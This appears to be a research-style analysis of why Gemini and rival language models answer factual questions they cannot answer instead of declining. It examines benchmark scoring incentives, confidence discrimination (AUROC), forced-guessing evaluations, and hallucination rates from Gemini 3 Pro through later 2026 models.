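Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%, and the share would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

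Suppose a model with Gemini 3 Pro's approximate results, 53 right answers and 41 wrong ones, raises the confidence it requires before answering until it withholds half of its wrong answers. If its confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, it would also lose about 10 right answers with the AUROC of 0.73 that Gemini 3 Flash had on MMLU, or about 16 with the 0.64 from the SimpleQA questions. Shuffler would lose 26 or 27.

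Withholding those answers would raise the Omniscience Index from 12 to about 22 in the better case and 16 in the worse one. Gemini 3 Pro may differ from Flash in discrimination, the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the two are similar, Pro could have chosen which questions to decline far better than chance, though its accuracy would have dropped noticeably. Its high hallucination rate would then come from both mediocre discrimination and a very low confidence threshold for answering.

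Stated confidence may not be a pure estimate of correctness, however. Kumaran found that it was usually a better predictor of whether a model would later decline to answer than of whether its answer was right. Across 16 combinations of four reasoning models and four benchmarks, the median difference in AUROC was 0.16. This could happen because the models decline whenever their confidence is below a threshold. But in models that don't reason before answering, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could explain, and the remainder was still related to declining but had little relation to correctness.

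Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence partly reflects how ready it is to stand by an answer, which can vary independently of whether the answer is right. This complicates the simple threshold account. A developer could train a model to sound less sure and decline more often without making it better at recognising errors.

### Expressing uncertainty in words

Yona and colleagues argue that most gains on factual questions have come from models storing more facts, not from models getting better at distinguishing the facts they have stored from those they haven't. They suspect that improving this ability is inherently difficult, so they propose that models still give uncertain answers but state how uncertain those answers are. They define a hallucination as a confident error.

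Yona and colleagues call the goal "faithful uncertainty". The doubt expressed in an answer should match how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. For example, a model that gives 1871 as a founding year in six attempts out of ten, and other years in the rest, should say that the year may be 1871. The model can do this without knowing whether 1871 is correct. However, this approach can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, which they call an honest mistake.

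Yona and colleagues cite their group's 2024 research, which found that leading models before Gemini 2.5 usually sounded confident even when they were internally uncertain. The closed-book benchmarks can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro does better, since their grades don't record how sure an answer sounds.

Yona and colleagues discuss the objection that a model's internal activity may signal the truth better than its words do, and that researchers need better ways to read it. Kumaran's work on Gemma 4 31B offers some evidence on this. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal state just after it answered a SimpleQA question predicted whether it would later decline, with an AUROC of about 0.94. Their AUROC for whether the answer was right was only about 0.66, no better than combining the model's stated confidence with its answer probabilities. A more sophisticated method might find more,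 and Gemini may differ from Gemma. Outside researchers can't run the same test on Gemini 3 Pro because Google has not released its weights.

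## Why the models answered instead of declining

On FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 1.9% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4%. The best-known explanation for such low rates is that developers compete on tests that give no credit for declining, so a model that guesses gets a better score. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same tests and some of their models declined far more often. Google has published very little about how it trained Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 to handle questions they can't answer.

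### When a guess pays

When answers are graded on accuracy alone, a guess with probability q of being right scores q on average, while declining scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score even when the guess is very unlikely to be right.

The F1-score equals 2c / (N + T), where c is the number of correct answers, N the number of questions and T the number attempted. Answering one more question adds 2q to the top of the fraction on average and exactly 1 to the bottom. The score therefore rises if

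(2c + 2q) / (N + T + 1) > 2c / (N + T)

This simplifies to q > c / (N + T), which is half the current F1-score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1-score of 55.6 on SimpleQA Verified, so a guess raised its expected score if the chance of being right was above about 28%. The threshold is below 50% for any model with an F1-score below 100. Wei and colleagues correctly warned that guessing always helps above 50%, but they mentioned only that figure.

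The Omniscience Index adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score when the probability of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer subtracted L points instead, that probability would have to be above L / (1 + L).

| Score | A guess pays if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% |
| F1-score, for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% |
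| Half a point off for a wrong answer | 33% |
| Omniscience Index (one point off) | 50% |
| Three points off | 75% |
| Nine points off | 90% |

The next table shows how Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on SimpleQA Verified would have changed if it had declined 100 of the questions it answered. In one case each of those answers had a 40% chance of being right, and in the other a 10% chance. The last column applies the Index's scoring to the same test.

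| | Accuracy | F1-score | Right minus wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 55.3% | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| Declines 100 answers with a 40% chance | 51.3% | 54.3 | 13.7 |
| Declines 100 answers with a 10% chance | 54.3% | 57.5 | 19.7 |

A developer that wants the best F1-score should train its model to answer when it is 40% confident and decline when it is 10% confident, but one that wants the best accuracy should train it never to decline. Google DeepMind reported SimpleQA Verified results for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as accuracy.

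The F1-score alone doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro declined only 11 of the 1,000 questions. It answered 436 wrongly, and many of those answers probably had less than a 28% chance of being right. Declining those questions would have raised its F1-score, if the model could have identified them. This threshold rises as a model improves. If Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly everything, its F1-score was about 72, and it should have declined any question it had less than about a 36% chance of getting right.

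Google had little opportunity to tune either model for the Omniscience Index, because Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark two days before Gemini 3 Pro came out. SimpleQA had been public for more than a year by then.

### How pretraining produces wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why models guess. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which includes a new experiment with Gemini 3 Pro among the models tested.

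Their argument begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the easier task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. The researchers then prove that, apart from some small corrections,

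error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

Birthdays illustrate the factor of two. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess whether a proposed date is right, so it errs about half the time. If it has to name the date itself, it errs nearly every time, because only one of the 365 possible dates is right.

The number of such facts depends on how often facts recur in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. This prediction uses an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. When many items in a sample appear only once, many others are probably missing from it. The unavoidable errors are on those missing facts, and the model may still be right about facts it has seen once, since it can memorise them.

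The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats each answer as random. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the proof can treat the date as if it were drawn after training, so nothing the model has learned can help it answer.

The theorem applies even if the training text contains no errors, but only to models that are roughly calibrated, as pretraining tends to make them. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never give a false answer, but it would be useless at predicting text. Developers can change how a model answers in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, so the theorem explains why a newly pretrained model makes things up, but not why Gemini still did so when Google released it.

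Missing facts also can't account for all of Gemini's errors. On WikiProfile, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 87% of the facts it failed to recall. Kalai and colleagues allow for a second cause, which is that a model may represent some facts poorly. Their example is book and article references, which have been a well-known source of hallucinations even though they tend to appear many times in the training text.

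### Tests that give no credit for declining

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still give wrong answers after post-training because of how developers measure progress. Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and model versions. If the tests count "I don't know" as a failure, those choices will favour models that guess.

The researchers examined ten benchmarks used on prominent leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies out of 10. Its instructions might still favour guessing, because a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some factual errors gets 5 or 6.

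Kalai and colleagues point out that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (a short document describing the model and its test results) included three of the tests on their list, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. They also cite Google's launch post for Gemini 3 as an example of a developer using accuracy as the headline result for SimpleQA, contrary to what SimpleQA's creators intended.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. GPT-5 thinking mini got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

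### Gemini 3 Pro and three rivals on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put the full SimpleQA set to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The instructions for running their code, in *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They used the following instructions:

- The bare question, with no mention of scoring.
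- The question with a statement that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.
- The question with a stated reward for declining, worth 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. These rewards create the same incentives as penalties of one, three and nine points for a wrong answer.

With each instruction, the researchers also tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered the question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the researchers kept the first answer. If not, the researchers recorded "I don't know".

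The table shows the results for the bare question, as percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers and declined questions are calculated from rounded published scores, so they could be off by a point or two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
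| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers and only a seventh of its right ones. This is direct evidence that the model's behaviour contained useful information about which answers were wrong. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, the result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86, well above the 0.64 Kumaran found for Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence on SimpleQA questions. However, the check compares two answers, so the same information may not be available to the model when it writes a single reply.

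The check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 10 points, left its F1-score almost unchanged at about 71 or 72, and raised its right-minus-wrong score from 43 to 52. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would reject the version with the check, even though it gave a third as many wrong answers.

The next table shows how the models responded to the instructions without the check. The right-minus-wrong score is per 100 questions, as on the Omniscience Index.

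| Model | Accuracy, bare question | Accuracy, told to guess | Right minus wrong, bare question | Right minus wrong, told that declining earns 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 71% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 50% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 49% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 46% | 7 | 14 |

Telling Gemini 3 Pro to guess made no difference to its accuracy, presumably because it was already guessing. Telling it that declining earned credit raised its score by only 3 points, the smallest gain of the four models, partly because it had fewer wrong answers to avoid. But it would have gained 28 points if it had declined every question it got wrong and kept all its right answers, so it achieved only about a tenth of its possible gain. Grok 4 achieved about two-fifths of theirs, GPT-5 nearly a third and Claude Opus 4.5 about a quarter.

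When the scoring was equivalent to losing three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. Most declined more often as the reward for declining rose, but not nearly often enough.

The researchers used each model's default settings and didn't try to equalise cost, so they don't present the results as a controlled comparison between companies.

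### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should state how they score wrong answers in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. In the 2025 version, the added text begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", and then gives a penalty of t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 75%, the penalty is three points. (The preprint lists it as two, which doesn't match its own formula.)

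Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some human exams, including the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The researchers would add to it by telling the model the penalty, so that one model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how readily it answers. When the penalty is unstated, a model that often declines to answer scores better if the penalty is high, and one that answers more readily scores better if it is low. The researchers also want to change the popular benchmarks, including programming tests such as SWE-bench, because they think a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds of accuracy scores.

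In the researchers' experiment, an open rubric removed the conflict between raising accuracy and reducing errors. When the instructions called for a best guess, Gemini 3 Pro chose the better of its two answers, and its accuracy rose from 71% to 73%. When declining earned half credit, the consistency check raised its score from 46 to 55. Developers would have a reason to add the extra step under either instruction.

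The main objection is that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained to follow stated penalties perfectly could still guess whenever a user asked a plain question. The AA-Omniscience prompt is closer to ordinary use in that it doesn't state a penalty. Gemini 3 Pro's 3-point gain also suggests that the instruction alone does little for a model that hasn't been trained to respond to such instructions.

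### Epoch AI's instruction to guess

Evaluators can also remove the effect of declining from a benchmark by asking every model to guess. Epoch AI began doing this in its SimpleQA Verified runs on 27 August 2026, on the advice of Generality Labs. After each question, it now asks for the model's single best guess in a note that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". To choose the wording, it tried nine instructions, and the question with no instruction, on 12 models, using all 1,000 questions each time.

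When given only the question, the models had declined to answer at very different rates. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new instruction cut the average decline rate across the retested models from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI then retired the old scores.

The argument for this method is that accuracy on the bare question depends on both what a model knows and how willing it is to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA right when asked the bare question and 21.8% when told to guess, while OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% and 20.2%. o4-mini therefore looked more knowledgeable on the bare question, but GPT-5 mini scored higher when both were told to guess.

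The gains from forced guessing are fairly small, because models tend to decline questions they would have got wrong. When GPT-5 mini was told to guess, it attempted 62 more questions in every 100 and got about six more right, so it had been right to decline at least nine times out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5 had declined roughly 33% of questions and got about a quarter of those right when told to guess, a gain of nine points. Forced guessing narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Opus 4.5 from 34 points to 25, so most of that lead reflects a difference in what the models could recall.

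An accuracy score with forced guessing doesn't measure how often a model misleads its users, because nearly every question the model can't answer becomes a wrong answer. But it does less harm to developers' incentives than it might seem to, because Epoch AI in effect tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty. A model that guesses when told to, but declines when a user asks a question without that instruction, loses no points on this test. Under the old method, it would have lost points for declining.

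### Reasoning training

Some developers may have made guessing worse while training their models to reason. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that the models should decline. Many of these lack essential information. For example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the prescribed dose in milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer.

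Researchers at Meta compared two open-weight reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on. The reasoning models were a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and s1.1, which was built on Qwen 2.5 32B. They declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science, and often invented the missing information. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did, which suggests that they sometimes produced signs of uncertainty and then answered anyway.

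A second comparison followed one model, Tülu 3, through the stages of its post-training. The model mostly got better at declining when its developers trained it on example replies and then on human preferences. It got worse in the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only right answers biases a model towards definite replies. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive, but here it acts directly during training.

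This explanation is plausible for Gemini. Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 are reasoning models, and Google trained Gemini 3 Pro with reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. But the only Gemini model the study tested was the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, and questions with missing information are different from questions about obscure facts. The study also used a language model to judge whether each reply counted as declining, and its judgments matched human labels only 88% of the time.

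On factual questions, however, models often decline more with reasoning. In 2024, Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini declined to answer 28.5% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o mini, although the two had almost the same accuracy. The original Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience with reasoning switched on. That result doesn't contradict AbstentionBench, because switching reasoning on is different from training a model to reason. But these results show that a reasoning model can decline more often, so reasoning training alone is unlikely to explain Gemini's low rates of declining.

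### The same tests, different habits

Models from different companies decline questions at very different rates, which is evidence that public tests don't determine how often models guess. When Wei and colleagues introduced SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of the questions and Claude 3 Haiku 75%, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. The difference predates the benchmark, since all three models were released before it existed.

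Model size doesn't explain the gap either. Smaller models store fewer facts, so they should decline more often. But in Epoch AI's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite declined to answer only 16% of SimpleQA Verified questions, compared with 60% for GPT-5 Mini and 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored nine points higher on SimpleQA if Anthropic had trained it to guess by default, and its F1-score would have risen slightly. Anthropic may have accepted a lower score in exchange for fewer wrong answers, or it may have trained for caution for other reasons. Either way, leaderboard pressure was not strong enough to make Anthropic train the model to guess.

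A company can quickly change how often its models decline to answer. OpenAI's small reasoning models went from declining 1% of SimpleQA questions (o4-mini) to 52% (GPT-5 thinking mini), while the field's main tests still gave no credit for declining. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a wrong answer below no answer, and avoiding wrong answers may have mattered more to the company than the accuracy lost by declining.

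The incentive explanation is therefore best used to explain why guessing persists unless a developer works against it. It explains well why Gemini's guesses didn't lower Google's headline scores, but not why Google's models guessed so much more than Anthropic's. That difference must come from choices the companies made, such as which replies they rewarded in training and which test results they used to select a model.

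### What Google has disclosed

Google has described training a Gemini model to decline, but only for the first generation. *Gemini* (2023), the report on that generation, lists "hedging" as one of three goals for factual accuracy, meaning that the model should acknowledge when it can't answer a prompt that is unanswerable. Gemini Pro hedged correctly in 0% of test cases without special training and 69.3% with it. So Google knew how to train this behaviour two years before Gemini 3, at least for prompts that have no answer. Obscure questions that do have an answer are harder, because the model has to distinguish facts it has learned from those it hasn't.

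The section on factual accuracy in Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the company trained the models to use Google Search, reason about the results and send further queries to check an answer. It presents SimpleQA as a measure of the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0% on that test, up from 24.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The section doesn't mention training the models to decline when they have no search tool.

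Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists hallucinations among the general limitations of such models. It lists the broad types of post-training data, including human preferences and reinforcement learning data, but doesn't mention declining to answer. Its test for "unjustified refusals" covers borderline requests under Google's safety policies, not questions the model can't answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data.

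These documents show that Google treated SimpleQA as a measure of factual accuracy and put much of its effort into search. It is only an inference from the models' behavior that Google chose versions of Gemini for their SimpleQA accuracy or deliberately set a low threshold for answering. The same behavior could also have arisen because Google expected Gemini to search when it lacked a fact, and so had little reason to train it to decline questions it couldn't answer from memory.

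Google DeepMind states in Gemini 3 Pro's model card that the model is not a modification or fine-tuned version of an earlier one, so it can't have inherited the habit of answering instead of declining through Gemini 2.5 Pro's weights. Google most likely reproduced the habit by using similar training data, rewards or tests for both models. Gemini 3 Pro's training data also include text written by AI models, which could have passed on the habit if some of it came from earlier versions of Gemini.

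## What happened when later Gemini models declined more often

In February 2026, three months after Gemini 3 Pro, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered about as many AA-Omniscience questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro and gave about two-fifths fewer wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon went further in September. These models show that a model can recall many facts and still decline most of the questions it can't answer. It is less clear how Google achieved this and how many correct answers were lost as a result.

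### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports 53% accuracy, comparable to Gemini 3 Pro's, and a 50% hallucination rate, down from 88%. That means about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 41. The Omniscience Index rose from 13 to 30, almost entirely because declined or partial answers replaced wrong ones.

A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining at random, but that would not have produced this result. Gemini 3 Pro would have had to give up about 22 right answers to get rid of 17 wrong ones, lowering its accuracy to about 31%. About 43% of the answers it gave would still have been wrong, compared with 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Greater knowledge can't explain this improvement, because accuracy didn't rise.

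Later figures suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost very few right answers by declining more often. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues' results page listed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 56%, the third highest of any model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's Index as 33. By September, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy at 55%. The loss was therefore probably about one right answer per 100 questions, and may have been zero.

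A different grader produced the September figure. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human judgment. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed close to its earlier level, so lenient grading by another Google model can't explain much of that accuracy. The original grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the grader must have changed at least once before August, which may be why several models' scores rose slightly between November 2025 and March 2026.

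### GPT-5.5 and the Claude models

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took first place in accuracy in April 2026, with 57%. Its Index was only 20, so it gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions and had a hallucination rate of about 86%. Gemini 3 Pro's results in November 2025 were nearly the same. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 gave perhaps two more right answers per 100 questions and about 15 more wrong ones.

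OpenAI's rate fell from 81% for GPT-5 to 51% for GPT-5.1, rose to about 86% for GPT-5.5, then fell back to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was also more accurate than GPT-5.5, so the latest drop did not depend on reduced factual knowledge.

Anthropic's models, which had been among the most cautious in 2025, became more accurate and more likely to guess. The rate was 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. In August 2026, the results page of Jackson and colleagues listed Claude Fable 5 first in accuracy at 65%, and its Index of 43 implies a rate of about 63%. In September, Jackson and colleagues reported that its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, had an accuracy of 67% and the same Index, which implies a rate of about 73%.

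The table gives the 2026 results on the original version of AA-Omniscience. The wrong answers, the share of answers that were wrong, and the rates marked "about" are calculated from the published figures. The share leaves out partial and declined replies.

| Figures from | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of answers wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
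| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 50% | 24 | 31% | 30 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 57% | about 86% | 37 | 39% | 20 |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 61% | about 62% | 24 | 28% | 37 |
| August | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | about 63% | 22 | 25% | 43 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 73% | 24 | 26% | 43 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19 | 23% | 43 |
| September | Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8 | 13% | 42 |

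Models with 50–57% accuracy guessed at anywhere from 15% to 86% of the questions they missed, so how much a model knows does not determine how often it guesses. The most accurate models still guessed at more than half of the questions they missed. Claude Fable 5.1 nonetheless gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, because it missed only a third of the questions.

### Gemini 4 Argon and the cost of declining

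Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model scoring at least 45 on the Intelligence Index, its overall ranking of language models. Out of every 100 questions, Argon answered seven or eight wrong and declined or only partially answered more than 40.

Earlier models with low rates also tended to have low accuracy. In April, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17%. It was not among the top three on the Index, so it scored no higher than GPT-5.5's 20, which implies an accuracy of about 32% or less. In August and September, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that can't have answered many questions correctly. Argon was unusual because it combined a low rate with 50% accuracy.

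On the April and September figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 55 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, while Argon gave 50 right answers and seven or eight wrong ones. Argon therefore gave about 15 fewer wrong answers, but also five fewer right ones.

On the Omniscience Index, the exchange breaks even at one to one, so Argon gained about 10 points from avoiding errors beyond what it lost in accuracy. More generally, if a wrong answer costs L times as much as a right answer is worth, the change in value per 100 questions is

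15L − 5

This is positive whenever L is above one-third, so a user would prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro only if they considered a wrong answer less than a third as bad as a right answer is good. In a ranking by accuracy, where L is zero, Argon ranks below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

If the two models knew the same facts, Argon declined about 20 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro would have answered, and a quarter of those answers would have been right, compared with 71% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers overall. If Argon had declined at random, it would have lost about 37 right answers to avoid the same 15 errors. Argon may still have had a better than even chance of being right on some of the questions it declined, and by the Index's scoring it should have answered those.

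GPT-6 Astra reached nearly the same Index with 13 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon and about 11 more wrong ones. Astra is the better choice when a wrong answer does no more harm than a right answer does good, and Argon is better when the harm is at least 1.2 times the good.

### AA-Omniscience version 1.1

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the benchmark with version 1.1 and adopted the new version for the Intelligence Index. It has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 published questions and those that had become too easy to separate the models, added some new questions, and revised others that were ambiguous or had errors.

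Leaving out easy questions lowers accuracy without changing how a model behaves. Suppose a model gets 55 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and the testers drop 10 that it got right. Its accuracy falls from 55% to 50% and its Index from 33 to about 26. Its hallucination rate stays at 49%, because the test still includes all 45 questions it didn't get right.

The actual effect was smaller. Models scored two points lower on average, but the median change was only 0.6 points, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

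Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the main results for the Gemini 4 models on the new version. The accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5, the rate for Claude Fable 5.1 and both columns on wrong answers are calculated from the models' other scores.

| Model, version 1.1 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of answers wrong | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
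| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 21% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22 | 24% | 46 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 50%. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave about seven fewer right answers than Claude Opus 5.5 and about 13 fewer wrong ones. Roughly one in five of Opus 5.5's answers was wrong, compared with one in 14 of Carbon's.

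Carbon gave 10 more right answers than Argon and only two or three more wrong ones. Carbon had either learned more facts or had a lower threshold for answering, and probably both. If the two had learned the same facts, Argon declined questions that it would have answered correctly about four times in five. That much caution would have lowered its Net Score, and would help only a user who considered a wrong answer about four times as bad as a right answer is good.

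Argon's rate fell from 15% on version 1 to 4% on version 1.1, even though the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, graded both. Corrected questions may explain part of the fall, since faulty ones matter most for a model that makes few errors. But the corrections should also have lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate, which moved only from 51% to 50%. Google may also have changed Argon between the September and October tests. A shift this large is a good reason not to read Argon's 4% as a further fall from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50%.

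Artificial Analysis published a new set of sample questions with version 1.1. It reports that, across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Outsiders can therefore use the public questions to check a model's overall score fairly well. Developers can also train on them, so the check will become less reliable over time.

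Some press reports gave the wrong hallucination rate for Carbon. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported 4.2%, but Artificial Analysis gives 11% for the same benchmark. The 4.2% figure is almost certainly Argon's, which rounds to 4%.

### A ranking that rewards declining

With its weights of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate, the Intelligence Index can reward declining more than the Net Score does. Let A be a model's accuracy, H its hallucination rate and q the chance that a particular answer is right. Withholding that answer raises the model's overall score if

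q < 1 / [(1 − H) + 2(1 − A)]

The formula follows from how withholding an answer affects accuracy and the hallucination rate. Accuracy falls if the answer would have been right. The hallucination rate falls either way, because withholding a wrong answer reduces the number of wrong answers, and withholding a right one adds a missed question without adding a wrong answer.

For a model with Gemini 3 Pro's launch results, the threshold is about 96%, so it would gain from withholding almost any answer it wasn't nearly certain of. The threshold is about 71% for a model with Gemini 3.1 Pro's results and 58% for one with Carbon's. At Argon's level on version 1.1, it is 50%, the same as on the Net Score. A developer who wants to rank high here now has a strong reason to reduce guessing, but less reason to push the rate as low as Argon's.

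The effect on the total is small, however. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the Intelligence Index. Its accuracy was ten points higher, which added one point to that lead, and its higher hallucination rate subtracted about a third of a point.

### Moving the threshold

The falling rates have three possible explanations. Gemini 3 Pro may already have had usable signs of which answers were unreliable, and Google only raised the threshold for answering. Google may instead have trained the later models to produce better signs. Or the later models may have known more, in which case the right answers they gained would hide some of those they lost by declining.

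A rough calculation can test whether a higher threshold would have been enough. It starts from Gemini 3 Pro's figures from March 2026, about 56 right answers and 40 wrong ones per 100 questions, and assumes that the model's confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. The table shows how many right answers Gemini 3 Pro would lose by withholding enough answers to match each later model's number of errors. The first two levels of discrimination come from Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence. The third is inferred from Gemini 3 Pro's results in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, which compared two answers to the same SimpleQA question.

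| Discrimination (AUROC) | Right answers lost to match Gemini 3.1 Pro | Right answers lost to match Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 15 | 36 |
| 0.73 | 9 | 28 |
| 0.86 | 3 | 15 |
| Actual difference from Gemini 3 Pro | about 1 | about 6 |

A higher threshold for answering almost fully explains Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, if the model could use the information that the two-answer experiment revealed. The gap of two right answers per 100 could come from rounding and changes of grader. If the model had used stated confidence as weak as Gemini 3 Flash's to decide when to decline, it would have lost far more right answers than it did.

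Other evidence suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro was a modest revision of Gemini 3 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis, it had the same price and used only about 2% more tokens across the ten tests then in its Intelligence Index. It was slightly slower, at 114 tokens a second compared with about 124. If the two models share most of their training, Google probably changed the later stages, in which developers shape how a model replies. The small increase in tokens also makes it unlikely that the model cut its errors by spending much longer checking each answer, though the count covers all ten tests, not just AA-Omniscience.

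Argon's result is harder to explain this way. Even at the highest level of discrimination in the table, Gemini 3 Pro would have lost 15 right answers to make as few errors as Argon, and its accuracy would have been about 41%, compared with Argon's 50%. To match Argon with Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge, a model would need an AUROC of about 0.93. So Argon probably had better signs of its own errors, more knowledge, or both.

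### Better confidence or more knowledge

Training that rewards declining over answering wrongly could have made the model better at predicting its own errors, by teaching it which features of a question go with failure, such as an obscure subject or several competing candidates for the answer. In the ConfidenceBench study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score less than half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which fits this explanation. But the study did not test Gemini 3 Pro, so the improvement may have come before the hallucination rate fell. Higher accuracy also lowers the Brier score.

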